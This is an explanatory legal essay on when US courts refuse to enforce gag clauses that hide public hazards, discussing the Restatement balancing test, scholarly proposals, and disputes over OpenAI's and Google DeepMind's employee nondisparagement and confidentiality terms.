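# When Courts Refuse to Enforce Agreements That Conceal Public Hazards

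## Gag clauses and a court's power to refuse them

A gag clause is a contract term that forbids a person to disclose information or to criticise. It may be a nondisclosure clause, which protects facts that one side wants to keep confidential, or a nondisparagement clause, which bars negative statements whether or not they reveal anything secret. Courts in the United States ordinarily enforce both, but they have long had the power to refuse when enforcement would harm the public. The argument for refusal is called the public-policy defence. A few state legislatures have also passed sunshine-in-litigation statutes, which limit secrecy about public dangers in court orders, settlements or, in some states, contracts generally.

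The best-known disputes over such secrecy involve tobacco, tyres and medicines. The same rules now affect AI developers. Their employees may learn of a dangerous capability or a skipped safety test before any regulator does, and have often promised to keep quiet about their work.

Nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses restrict different kinds of speech. Truth defeats a defamation claim, but it does not excuse a breach of a nondisparagement clause unless the contract makes an exception for true statements. A researcher who quotes a developer's published safety report and calls the company reckless may therefore breach a nondisparagement clause without disclosing anything confidential. Posting an unpublished test result without comment may instead breach a confidentiality clause.

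Most people first encounter a gag clause when they take a job. The employment contract, or a confidentiality agreement that comes with it, typically covers whatever the employee learns at work and still applies after she leaves. An employer may also offer a departing employee severance pay in return for silence and a release of legal claims. In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for workplace rights, sharply restricted nondisparagement terms in severance agreements, but its decision did not cover supervisors (IT Brew, 2024). Gag clauses also appear in settlements, where an injured person takes a payment and agrees not to discuss the injury or the product. An employee who signs at hiring cannot know what she will later have to conceal, but the parties to a settlement usually know exactly what the danger is, so their consent is better informed and the concealment is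 more deliberate.

A protective order is a court order that restricts what the parties to a lawsuit may do with information obtained in the case. It can look much like a nondisclosure agreement, and the parties often draft it together. In federal court, a judge needs "good cause" to issue one, such as the protection of a trade secret. Anyone who violates the order risks punishment for contempt of court, so a litigant who thinks it hides a hazard must obey it while asking the judge to change it. An employee under a gag clause can instead speak first and argue afterwards that no court should enforce her promise, but she is liable for breaking it if that argument fails.

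### How the defence reaches a judge

Usually the employer sues for breach of contract. It has to prove the contract and the breach, and it may ask for damages or an injunction ordering the employee to stop talking. The employee can answer that the court should give no remedy even if she broke her promise. She normally has to raise this defense herself and show which public policy enforcing the agreement would violate.

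Someone who freely signed a gag clause can still escape it by objecting that it is against public policy. Lord Mansfield, the English chief justice, conceded in *Holman v Johnson* (1775) that such an objection sounds "very ill in the mouth of the defendant", but explained that courts allow it for the sake of general policy, not for the defendant's benefit. For the same reason, a judge may raise the objection even if neither side does.

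An employee who does not want to risk breaking the agreement can first sue for a declaration, a judgment that states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to pay. Federal courts can issue one only where an actual controversy exists. The Supreme Court held in *MedImmune v Genentech* (2007) that a party need not break a contract before seeking a declaration, but that case concerned a patent licence, and it is uncertain how far a judge would extend it to an employee whose former employer has made no threat. A company can also end such a case by promising not to sue. In *Already v Nike* (2013), the Court held that a broad and irrevocable promise not to sue left no controversy to decide.

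Another difficulty with suing first is that the employee has to tell the court what she wants to reveal. Judges can manage this through in camera inspection, reading the disputed documents privately before deciding whether they may stay secret.

If the employee wins, the form of the ruling affects how much protection she gets. A void term never had legal effect, while an unenforceable term exists but a court will not give a remedy for its breach. A judge who refuses to enforce a clause against one disclosure may leave it in force against later ones. Courts can also sever the offending part of a contract, striking it out and enforcing the rest. Careful drafters try to avoid the problem with a carve-out, which is wording that permits some disclosures, usually reports to government agencies.

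### The unruly horse

American courts took the public policy doctrine from England, where judges disagreed about how far it should reach. In *Richardson v Mellish* (1824), the defendant had broken an agreement about the command of a ship in the East India Company's service, and argued that the agreement violated public policy. The Court of Common Pleas enforced it. Justice Burrough called public policy "a very unruly horse", because a judge who gets on it never knows where it will carry him. Chief Justice Best worried that a court looks only at the particular case and lacks the means to settle doubtful questions of policy.

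The House of Lords was bolder in *Egerton v Brownlow* (1853), a case about a will. The Earl of Bridgewater had left large estates to Lord Alford on terms that took them away from Alford's heirs if he died without becoming a marquess or duke. Most of the judges whom the Lords consulted thought the condition valid. The Lords struck it down, reasoning that a fortune that depends on a title tempts people to obtain the title corruptly. Nobody had to show that Alford had bribed anyone. Lord Truro stated the broad principle that no subject can lawfully do what "has a tendency to be injurious to the public". The word "tendency" matters for gag clauses because it lets a court consider what a promise tends to cause as well as what it has already caused.

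Sir George Jessel gave the classic reply in *Printing and Numerical Registering Co v Sampson* (1875). An inventor had sold his patent to a company and promised it his future patents of the same kind, then argued that such a promise was against public policy. Jessel held him to it, reasoning that public policy requires above all that competent adults have "the utmost liberty of contracting" and that courts enforce the bargains they freely make.

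Since Jessel, an employer defending a gag clause has been able to argue that enforcing it also serves the public, because people benefit from being able to rely on promises. That benefit is part of the confidentiality interest, meaning the private and public reasons for enforcing a promise of silence. The opposing disclosure interest is the public's reasons for having the information come out. Most American courts now weigh the two with the test in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a widely followed summary of the law, and refuse to enforce a clause only if the policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in it.

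### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, the agreement had nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms and barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

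The secrecy term probably accounted for much of the agreement's effect, because people who cannot mention an agreement cannot easily compare notes about it or ask in public whether it is lawful. Senior staff had just left OpenAI, and outsiders were guessing at the reasons. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* excerpts Piper's explanation that this agreement kept former employees from talking.

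Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that spring and did not sign. He told Vox that he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported that Kokotajlo expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. His refusal kept him free to criticise the company but did not cancel any confidentiality duties he had accepted as an employee.

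A departing employee in his position might have had arguments that didn't depend on public policy. A contract generally requires each side to give something, and an employee could argue that OpenAI gave nothing by letting her keep vested equity she already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". The strength of the employee's argument would have depended on the company's equity documents, which Vox reported gave it very wide powers over former employees' holdings.

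Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published leaked documents which, Gizmodo reported, carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. One document, from April 2023, was among the incorporation papers of the company that handled the equity. The signatures are hard to reconcile with Altman's claim that he didn't know, but they don't show whether he had read the relevant passages.

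On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork. It released former employees from their existing obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to the statement carried by Quartz. Those whom OpenAI had promised not to criticise therefore remained bound by their own promise.

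All of this concerned criticism and did not permit anyone to publish confidential information. On 4 June, a group that included current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to let employees take safety concerns to regulators and the public despite their confidentiality agreements.

### The letter to the SEC

A separate complaint concerned what employees could tell the government. On 1 July 2024, a representative of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The letter referred to a formal complaint already on file and asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage reports to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's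 non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had barred them from taking any government whistleblower award, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). They also objected that the nondisparagement terms had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. If the allegations are right, the agreements restricted even disclosures that carve-outs normally protect. A consent requirement is especially awkward for a company to defend because the employee must warn the company before she can report it.

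OpenAI answered that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process and that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with government agencies, as Press Herald (2024) reported. But a company can usually rewrite a policy on its own, and a policy does not necessarily override a signed contract that conflicts with it. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) seems to have had this in mind when he wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked whether OpenAI had changed the language of the agreements themselves, and requested copies. He also asked how many employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had granted it. The SEC would not confirm that a submission existed, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

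### Lifetime bans at Google DeepMind

Two years later a similar argument broke out at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on routing electricity more efficiently, stopped work the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. She formally resigned on 20 October and then criticised the company in public, although her contract barred her from doing so for life. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had been ready to lose her job over her activism, but the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

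Her departure led British colleagues to check their own contracts, where they found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clauses, and some compared the restriction to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

Nearly all the coverage of the clause goes back to one *Washington Post* article published on 3 November 2026. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the article relied on one employment contract that the newspaper had reviewed and interviews with two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. This is decent evidence that the clause exists, and Google has not denied it, but it shows little about how many people the clause covers. Google had not disclosed that number,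 according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

A Google executive told staff that the company does not enforce the restriction against former employees. A spokesperson told the *Post* that Google had recently removed the post-employment ban from contracts for new hires, and pointed to internal channels for safety concerns. "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," the spokesperson said, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google did not change its older contracts, and employees want the ban removed from those too. One of them told the *Post* that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

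The employees have a point about the value of an assurance. A Google executive's statement to a workforce is weaker than OpenAI's individual letters to its former staff, which told most of them that it released them. Someone who relied on the Google statement and was then sued could argue that Google had waived the clause, but only as a defendant against one of the richest companies in the world. The assurance also covers only people who have left, and even the new contracts lift the ban only once the job ends.

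The reported assurance is also about criticism, not confidential information. Liguori mostly criticized contracts that newspapers had already covered, so Google had little confidentiality interest in her silence. A colleague with unpublished test results would also have to worry about nondisclosure duties.

Because these are British contracts, a British statute would probably provide some of the protection that the public-policy defence provides in America. The Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a term void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", which covers certain reports of wrongdoing in the public interest but leaves out a lot of public criticism.

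| Clause | What it forbids | What it leaves free | What breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit agreement, before May 2024 | Criticism of OpenAI for life; disclosure of confidential information; any mention of the agreement | Neutral or favourable remarks that reveal nothing confidential; no exception for reports to the SEC, according to the whistleblowers | All vested equity, a penalty that also applied to refusal to sign |
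| OpenAI employee agreements, as alleged in the SEC letter | Giving confidential information to federal authorities without OpenAI's consent; accepting a whistleblower award | Reports that OpenAI approves in advance | Possible penalties, which press accounts do not specify |
| Google DeepMind contracts, older form | Public criticism of Google during employment and for life afterwards | Internal complaints; disclosures that British whistleblowing law protects | Dismissal for current staff; a lawsuit for anyone, though Google says it does not enforce the ban against leavers |
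| Google DeepMind contracts, new hires | Public criticism during employment | Criticism after leaving, subject to confidentiality duties | Dismissal or a lawsuit |

Liguori told Ette Media that the boundaries people perceive differ from the real ones (*'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'*, 2026). Nobody knows exactly where the real boundaries lie for clauses like these, because OpenAI and Google both backed down before a judge had to rule. A company that can cancel equity may not need a judge, since it can cancel the equity and leave the employee to sue.

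Suppose, though, that a developer in the United States does sue a former researcher for publishing internal tests in which a model gave working help with a biological weapon. The developer wants damages and an order to take the tests down. The researcher signed her contract freely and earned a good salary under it, and the developer can argue with some justification that parts of the document would be useful to an attacker. California's 2025 whistleblower law for frontier AI may not help her, since it protects reports to authorities and within the company, and she made the tests public. The judge then has to decide whether a remedy for this particular disclosure, made to this audience, would harm the public so much that the court should refuse to grant it.

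## How to weigh secrecy against disclosure at common law

In the researcher's case, most American judges would turn to section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, published the Restatement in 1981, and it binds a court only where that state's judges have adopted it. Under section 178, a judge first asks whether legislation makes the gag clause unenforceable. If it does, she doesn't need to weigh the competing interests. If it doesn't, she asks whether the interest in enforcing the clause is "clearly outweighed in the circumstances" by a public policy against enforcing such terms.

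### Has a legislature already decided?

Few statutes deal with gag clauses directly, and those that do have usually followed a scandal. In 1995 David Himmelstein, a professor at Harvard Medical School, revealed that the health insurer U.S. Healthcare forbade its doctors to say anything that might undermine patients' confidence in the company. The law professor Alan Garfield's *Promises of Silence* (1998) reports that by the following September sixteen states had banned gag clauses from doctors' contracts with such insurers. After the #MeToo movement, Congress passed the Speak Out Act of 2022, which makes gag clauses about sexual harassment and assault unenforceable if the parties agreed to them before the dispute arose. Florida voids contract terms that conceal a public hazard.

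Where a statute like these might apply, the judge only has to interpret it. For example, the Speak Out Act does not help a woman who signs a gag clause while settling a harassment claim, because her dispute arose before she signed.

More often, the employee can point only to a statute that does not directly address the agreement. Many whistleblower laws forbid an employer to dismiss someone for reporting a violation to an agency, but do not mention contracts. A judge could read such a law as overriding a contrary contract term, or treat it only as evidence of public policy and go on to weigh secrecy against disclosure. The employer will then argue that by protecting only reports to agencies, the legislature meant to leave every other disclosure to the contract. This inference is reasonable for dismissal but weaker for liability, because legislators who were thinking about dismissals may never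 have considered whether an employer should be able to sue people for speaking.

### The factors on each side

Section 178 lists three factors for the judge to consider in favour of enforcement and four against it. None has a fixed weight.

A court counts the parties' justified expectations in favor of enforcement. A company that shares a recipe with its staff is justified in expecting them to keep it secret. If it uses the same contract to hide a danger, it may be just as confident of their silence, but that expectation is much less justified.

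She also considers forfeiture, meaning what a party that has already performed would lose if the court released the other side. According to the Restatement's official comment, the case for enforcement becomes much stronger once someone has relied substantially on the promise. An employer that paid a year's salary forfeits little because it got a year's work in return, whereas a manufacturer that paid a large settlement mainly to buy silence forfeits a lot. The remaining factor in favour of enforcement is any special public interest in the term, such as when secrecy encourages research.

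To assess the case against enforcement, the judge considers how strong the opposing public policy is, based on legislation and earlier decisions, and how likely a refusal to enforce is to further it. If every newspaper already has the documents, a refusal reveals nothing new about this danger, although it may encourage the next employee who finds a danger to disclose it. The judge also considers how serious and deliberate any misconduct was and how directly it connects with the clause. The connection is very direct if a manager offers a witness money on the day of an accident to keep quiet about it, and looser if the witness signed a standard form when she was hired, years before anything went wrong.

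The word "clearly" favours the company, because a judge who finds the two sides about equal, or the case for disclosure slightly stronger, should enforce the clause. Under the official comment, a court should be reluctant to frustrate legitimate expectations unless doing so deters misconduct or avoids an improper use of the judicial process.

### Where judges find public policy

Section 179 gives the judge two sources of public policy. The first is relevant legislation, even if it does not concern contracts. The second is the need to protect some aspect of the public welfare. Judges have relied on this need in decisions against restraints of trade, harm to family relations and contracts to commit torts (civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud). The list is open-ended, so a court can recognise a policy that no earlier court has.

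This leaves judges a lot of freedom, and Garfield wanted to give them more guidance on promises of silence. He wrote after CBS cancelled an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, for fear of liability over Wigand's confidentiality agreement. Under Garfield's test, which restates section 178, a court should refuse enforcement if the interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the interest in confidentiality. He adds that the court should weigh these interests by looking at other areas of law in which lawmakers have already had to choose between secrecy and disclosure, and using their choices as a guide.

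Lawmakers have had to consider the public's interest in information in many areas of law. Legislators decide which records government agencies must release. Judges decide which conversations a witness may refuse to describe, and when publishing private facts about someone is a tort. Two people negotiating a gag clause have no reason to consider the public's interest, and the people endangered by the secret take no part in the negotiation.

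The First Amendment is a more doubtful source, because it restricts the government, while a gag clause is a private agreement. In 1985 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to use it to protect employees from being fired by private companies. Garfield thinks gag clauses are different, because a judge who awards damages for speech is using government power to punish it. But he calls the question open, and an employee would be unwise to rest her case on the First Amendment.

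### Trade secrets and concealed crimes

Garfield builds his test from two kinds of contract on which the answer is hardly in doubt. Courts should enforce a promise to protect a trade secret and refuse to enforce a paid promise to conceal a crime.

A trade secret is information that a business can use and that gives it an economic advantage because competitors don't have it. Many laws protect such information even without a contract. An employee who discloses it may be liable in tort, judges can issue protective orders to keep it out of public court files, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts it from release.

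An inventor must publish an invention to patent it, whereas the owner of a trade secret may keep it secret indefinitely. But the Supreme Court held in *Kewanee Oil v Bicron* (1974) that patent law does not displace state trade secret law, and legislators have generally accepted that protecting trade secrets encourages invention and discourages theft. A contract that protects a trade secret therefore supports a choice lawmakers have already made.

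This reasoning doesn't extend to a promise to keep quiet about everything one learns at work. Courts often refuse to enforce such promises as restraints of trade, because people cannot work in a field without using its general know-how. But those decisions protect competition and may not help an employee who wants to warn the public. In *Snepp v United States* (1980), the Supreme Court found them irrelevant to the case of a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency review he had promised.

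The laws that courts borrow from favour disclosing crimes. Most states punish "compounding", which means accepting payment for a promise not to report an offence. Under the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code on which many states have based their own, a person who fails to report a crime, or promises silence without being paid, is not guilty of compounding. Whistleblower laws also encourage employees to report crimes, and an employee's duty of loyalty does not require her to conceal her employer's crimes. A court that enforced a contract to hide a crime would undermine all of these laws. Under the first *Restatement of Contracts* (1932), it made no difference whether the crime was minor or the accused was innocent.

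Even here the limits are uncertain. The Model Penal Code gives victims a defence to compounding if they accept no more than reasonable compensation for the harm. Its drafters thought courts should enforce these settlements, because otherwise an offender could avoid prosecution by promising to pay and then not pay. The offence covers only silence towards law enforcement, and Garfield leaves open whether a promise not to tell a newspaper or a relative about a crime could be binding.

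### Torts and lawful dangers

Between these extremes are contracts that hide torts and contracts that hide dangerous but lawful conduct. Garfield starts with a man who negligently breaks his neighbour's window and pays a witness not to tell her. The public has a strong interest in disclosure, because tort law compensates injured people and this neighbour can't claim compensation without knowing whom to sue. The man's only interest in secrecy is to escape responsibility, so a court should refuse to enforce the promise.

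An employer has a better argument than the window-breaker, because it must share sensitive information with its staff to function, and can't do so if they are free to repeat it. Garfield accepts this, but finds little in the law that would extend the protection to information about the employer's own wrongdoing. Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an employee may reveal confidential information to protect a "superior interest" of a third person. Evidence of a tort is also unlikely to be a trade secret, since a business doesn't normally use it to compete. In 1972 a federal appeals court took much the same view when it declined to enforce a surveyor's promise of silence about an oil company that was taking its neighbours' oil.

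Employers can lawfully dismiss employees for many disclosures that no whistleblower statute protects, but Garfield argues that this doesn't justify enforcing a promise not to make them. A company may need to dismiss an employee it no longer trusts, but it doesn't follow that a court should order her to pay damages or stop talking. He applies the same reasoning to nondisparagement clauses. Because truth defeats a defamation claim, he would usually refuse to enforce a company's clause against true criticism, a position that goes well beyond current practice.

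Lawful but dangerous conduct is the hardest category, and Garfield gives no general answer for it. He thinks courts could easily find an overriding public interest in information about health and safety, even if nobody has committed a tort. But he concedes that an employer has a stronger case for secrecy when the information is a research result or an internal safety review. Drug and pesticide companies spend heavily on the safety studies that regulators require, and a competitor that obtained one could avoid that expense. Such a study may therefore qualify as a trade secret even if it shows the product is harmful.

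A court can distinguish between two reasons a company might lose money from disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court observed that if disclosure reveals harmful side effects and sales fall, the company has lost money because its product is worth less to customers. Trade secret law protects something different, the company's advantage over competitors. The observation came in a footnote and concerned the government's duty to compensate Monsanto, so it doesn't settle any contract case. But it suggests that a judge could ask whether disclosure would hurt the company because competitors could copy something or because customers would learn that they were in danger. Some documents would cause both kinds of harm if disclosed, and a court may then have to treat different pages differently.

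### Refusing whole classes of agreement

Garfield would have a judge examine each contract on its facts. *Hushing Contracts*, a 2019 article by Hoffman and Lampmann, argues for a broader rule for hush contracts, which it defines as nondisclosure agreements about sexual misconduct. Under that rule, courts would generally refuse to enforce these contracts, especially those that organisations draw up.

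Hoffman and Lampmann base their argument on externalities, the costs that a bargain imposes on people outside it. If a company pays one victim for silence, the offender stays in place and may harm others who had no say in the deal. Making sure that the victim really agreed therefore doesn't help much. Hoffman and Lampmann criticise New York's 2018 law for relying on the victim's consent in this way. It permitted a hush contract if the complainant preferred secrecy and accepted after a 21-day waiting period, which may protect her from pressure but doesn't protect the next victim.

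They would refuse enforcement even if the consent was careful and well advised. They also think refusals have value beyond the individual case, because by refusing, courts show that contract law serves the public as well as the parties.

The argument about outsiders applies equally to a defective car or a contaminated medicine. The general rule is harder to extend to employment agreements. A hush contract nearly always hides the kind of harm that worries Hoffman and Lampmann, but a typical employment agreement hides customer lists, product plans and, only occasionally, a danger to the public. A court that refused to enforce all such agreements would expose many harmless secrets to reveal the few harmful ones.

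Some critics of employment confidentiality agreements would still put the burden on the employer. The law professors Camilla Hrdy and Christopher Seaman argue that a broad confidentiality agreement can work like a noncompete, a promise not to work for a rival, and that courts should presume it unenforceable where it reaches beyond trade secrets. Courts usually closely examine the length, geographical reach and scope of noncompetes, but often enforce confidentiality agreements as written. Employees rarely have much power to negotiate either kind of agreement, and the threat of a lawsuit can keep them quiet about matters that no court would protect.

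This approach starts from workers' freedom to change jobs, and its supporters mostly want to limit what employers can claim as confidential. It would help an employee whose information is embarrassing but commercially useless, since she could win without proving any public danger. It would do much less for someone who reveals a trade secret that is also a hazard. The presumption does not cover trade secrets, so she would still need Garfield's balancing.

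### Objections to the defence

Chief Justice Best's worry in *Richardson v Mellish* about judges making policy has persisted. Arthur Corbin, a leading American contracts scholar, warned that the loudest claims about what serves the general welfare come from "the demagogue and the ignoramus". Legislators can at least hold hearings, and they answer to voters.

Garfield replies that his method keeps judges close to choices lawmakers have already made. He also points out that refusing enforcement only withdraws the court's help. The company may still ask its employees to keep quiet, and most of them probably will. Hoffman and Lampmann add that the doctrine is self-limiting, because judges develop it one case at a time and can reverse course more easily than a gridlocked legislature.

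The first of these replies is strong when the judge can point to a statute or an established tort, and weaker the more she relies on her own sense of the public welfare. The claim that courts can reverse course is less persuasive. A court can correct a mistake only if somebody breaks a similar promise and the parties litigate the breach, and Hoffman and Lampmann themselves note that contract disputes increasingly go to private arbitration.

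A balancing test is also hard to predict, which leaves companies unsure which secrets a court will protect and employees unsure whether they may speak. Garfield answers that courts have applied similarly open-ended tests to restraints of trade for centuries without halting commerce, and that ordinary trade secret agreements would remain enforceable. He also cites the English Law Commission, an official law reform body, which in 1981 recommended a comparable public-interest defence for contracts. Parliament did not enact the proposal, but English judges recognised such a defence themselves.

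These answers should reassure companies more than employees. A company with thousands of contracts can absorb an occasional loss. An employee decides only once whether to disclose and may face ruinous damages if she misjudges, so she will often stay silent even when a court would have ruled for her. Unpredictability is therefore a serious objection, but it mostly supports clearer rules in favour of disclosure, such as statutes. It gives little reason to abandon the defence where no statute exists.

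Another objection, made in 1991 by Arthur Miller, a leading scholar of civil procedure, is that many cases would not settle without confidentiality and the courts could not cope with the resulting trials. Plaintiffs might suffer too, because their silence is sometimes the most valuable thing they can offer in a settlement.

Some evidence on how limiting secrecy affects settlement comes from California's STAND Act of 2018, which banned settlement terms that conceal the facts of sexual harassment, assault and discrimination claims. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 250,000 case filings in Los Angeles from before and after the law took effect. Filings of the affected cases may have fallen slightly, at most a modest share took longer to resolve, and there was no convincing sign that the parties fought harder. The researchers also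 interviewed about two dozen lawyers, who said that cases still settled for similar or larger sums, although the researchers consider their evidence on the sums tentative.

The study makes it hard to argue that defendants will refuse to settle without secrecy, but it is weaker evidence about cases involving dangerous products. A manufacturer that settles one injury claim may fear thousands of similar claims if the facts come out, so silence could be worth far more to it than to a typical employer. California's law also still lets the parties hide the amount paid, which may be what many defendants most want to conceal.

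The most intuitive objection is that refusing enforcement is unfair, because it lets someone take $200,000 for her silence, break her word and keep the money. Lord Mansfield answered in *Holman v Johnson* that the court refuses for the public's sake and not for hers, which explains the result but doesn't make it more attractive. A better answer is that paying one person is a poor reason to leave the others in danger uninformed, when they never agreed to anything and got none of the money.

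The court can also decide separately whether to order repayment. In Garfield's example of the broken window, the judge could order the witness to return the money. But courts generally help neither party to such a bargain, and order repayment only in limited circumstances, for example if the payer would otherwise suffer a disproportionate loss or was not equally to blame. A company that bought silence about a danger it knew of would have trouble meeting those conditions. Still, a signer who knew what she was being paid to hide is in a weaker position than an employee who signed a standard form, because the forfeiture counts against her under section 178.

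### Severance and narrowing

A judge who won't enforce a gag clause against one disclosure need not throw out the whole contract. Under section 184 of the Restatement, a court may enforce the rest of the agreement in favor of a party who has not engaged in serious misconduct, if the unenforceable part was not essential to the exchange.

Most employment contracts easily meet the condition because they mainly exchange work for pay, so terms such as wages and notice periods remain enforceable. Settlements are more difficult. If an injured customer accepted $50,000 for her injuries and promised silence, a court can strike out the promise and still order the manufacturer to pay. If her claim was worth very little and the manufacturer offered $1 million because she had seen its internal test results, it was probably paying mainly for her silence. The rest of the deal may then be unenforceable too,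 and she may be unable to collect any money still owed.

A court can also narrow a single term. If a clause covers "all information" about the company, the judge may refuse to apply it to evidence of a danger while still protecting formulas and customer lists. Section 184 permits this only if the party seeking enforcement obtained the term in good faith and in accordance with reasonable standards of fair dealing. States differ, especially on noncompetes, where some courts will only strike out words, others will rewrite an excessive clause, and others reject it entirely.

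If judges do no more than narrow overbroad clauses, a company loses nothing by demanding silence about everything, because most employees will never go to court and will obey the clause as written. The good-faith requirement gives a judge a reason to refuse to narrow a clause that its drafters plainly meant to frighten people. But refusing to narrow any overbroad clause could leave real trade secrets protected only by tort law and statutes. A sensible judge would probably narrow a clause in an ordinary form contract and strike down one that the company wrote or used specifically to hide a hazard.

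### A chemist and a contaminated medicine

Suppose a chemist works for a company that makes children's cough syrup. When she was hired, she promised never to disclose anything she learned at work. Her tests show that three batches contain diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent that has killed children in several countries in contaminated medicines. Her managers read her report and ship the batches anyway. She emails the hospitals that bought them her laboratory file, which includes the test results and the syrup's secret formula. The company sues for damages and an injunction.

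| Section 178 factor | On these facts | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation that makes the term unenforceable | Assume her state has none. Federal drug law bans the shipment but does not void her promise. | Nobody; the judge goes on to weigh |
| Justified expectations | The company could rightly expect secrecy for its formula, but hardly for poisoned batches. | The company on the formula, the chemist on the results |
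| Forfeiture | The company has already had the work it paid for. | The chemist |
| Special public interest in enforcement | Secrecy protects investment in the formula and may encourage candid internal testing. | The company, moderately |
| Strength of the opposing policy | Shipping adulterated medicine is a federal crime, and tort law compensates people it injures. | The chemist, strongly |
| Likelihood that refusal furthers the policy | Hospitals can withdraw the bottles, and other chemists learn that they can give a warning. | The chemist |
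| Seriousness and deliberateness of misconduct | Children could die, and the managers knew. | The chemist, strongly |
| Directness of its connection with the term | She signed a general clause long before the contamination. | The company, slightly |

The judge should refuse to enforce the promise as it applies to the test results. The company's best argument is probably that managers have a reason to order fewer tests, or to keep the conclusions out of writing, if every worrying result may be disclosed outside the company. A judge should take that seriously when a chemist leaks a preliminary result that her colleagues are still checking. The argument has little force here, because the managers had a finished report and ignored it.

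The loose connection between the clause and the misconduct doesn't help the company either. The company didn't write the clause to hide poison, but it is now asking a court to use it that way. It also has little reason to complain about lost sales. Hospitals stopped buying the syrup because it was dangerous, and no competitor gained an advantage from learning which batches were bad.

Other confidentiality rules support the same result. Lawyers owe their clients one of the strictest duties of secrecy in American law, yet the American Bar Association's model rules permit them to reveal a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. It would be odd for a court to hold a chemist to a stricter duty than a lawyer, at least when the danger is as immediate as this one.

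The hospitals needed to know which batches were contaminated and with what, but they did not need the formula. A court could therefore narrow the clause, refusing any remedy for disclosure of the results but still ordering the chemist not to circulate the formula. It might even award damages if a competitor used the formula. Somebody in her position should therefore disclose no more than the warning requires.

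The chemist's case would be weaker if the syrup contained a legal additive at a legal dose and her new study suggested that the additive damages the livers of very young children. Nobody would have committed a crime, or perhaps even a tort. The company could say that regulators approved the dose, that one study proves little, and that the study cost millions and would be valuable to competitors. The policy against enforcement would be weaker and the managers' conduct less blameworthy, so the company might win because of the word "clearly". The chemist's case would be stronger if she had several consistent results, if the managers had suppressed them, and if she had published the warning without the underlying data.

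Whom she told would also matter. In the first version, her disclosure to the hospitals is easy to defend because they had the bottles on their shelves and could act that day. In the second version, there is no bad batch to withdraw. The public most needs someone with access to all the evidence to reconsider the dose, so the company could argue with some force that she should have taken her study to the drug regulator.

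## When the secret is reported to the authorities

An employee who signed a general gag clause and later notices something suspicious can rarely be sure that it is a crime, so the rule against paid promises to conceal a crime does not clearly protect her. American courts have mostly refused to enforce the clause against her anyway, provided that she reports her suspicion to someone with the power to act on it.

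### Crimes nobody has proved

In April 1967 Charles Lachman and others, who held an oil and gas lease in Oklahoma, hired Sperry-Sun to survey their well. The contract forbade Sperry-Sun to give any third party information about the well or the survey. The survey showed that the well slanted, crossing under a neighbouring tract at about 6,800 feet and drawing oil and gas from it. Sperry-Sun's employees told the owners of the rights there, who sued, won the proceeds of the well and had it plugged back to the boundary. The leaseholders then sued Sperry-Sun for breaking its promise.

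The leaseholders lost in the Tenth Circuit's *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972). Under Oklahoma law, taking a neighbour's gas was a civil wrong, and a crime if done knowingly. The leaseholders said their trespass was innocent. The court answered that the neighbours suffered the same injury either way. It applied Oklahoma's judge-made rule on concealed crimes to a concealed tort.

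The court also gave a practical reason, which helps employees more. If a promise of silence were binding until somebody proved a crime, a person who suspected one would have to break her contract and hope for a conviction, or keep quiet while the crime perhaps continued. The court considered the clause proper when the parties signed it. Part of it became unenforceable only because of what the survey found, so Sperry-Sun would presumably still have been liable for selling the same data to a rival driller.

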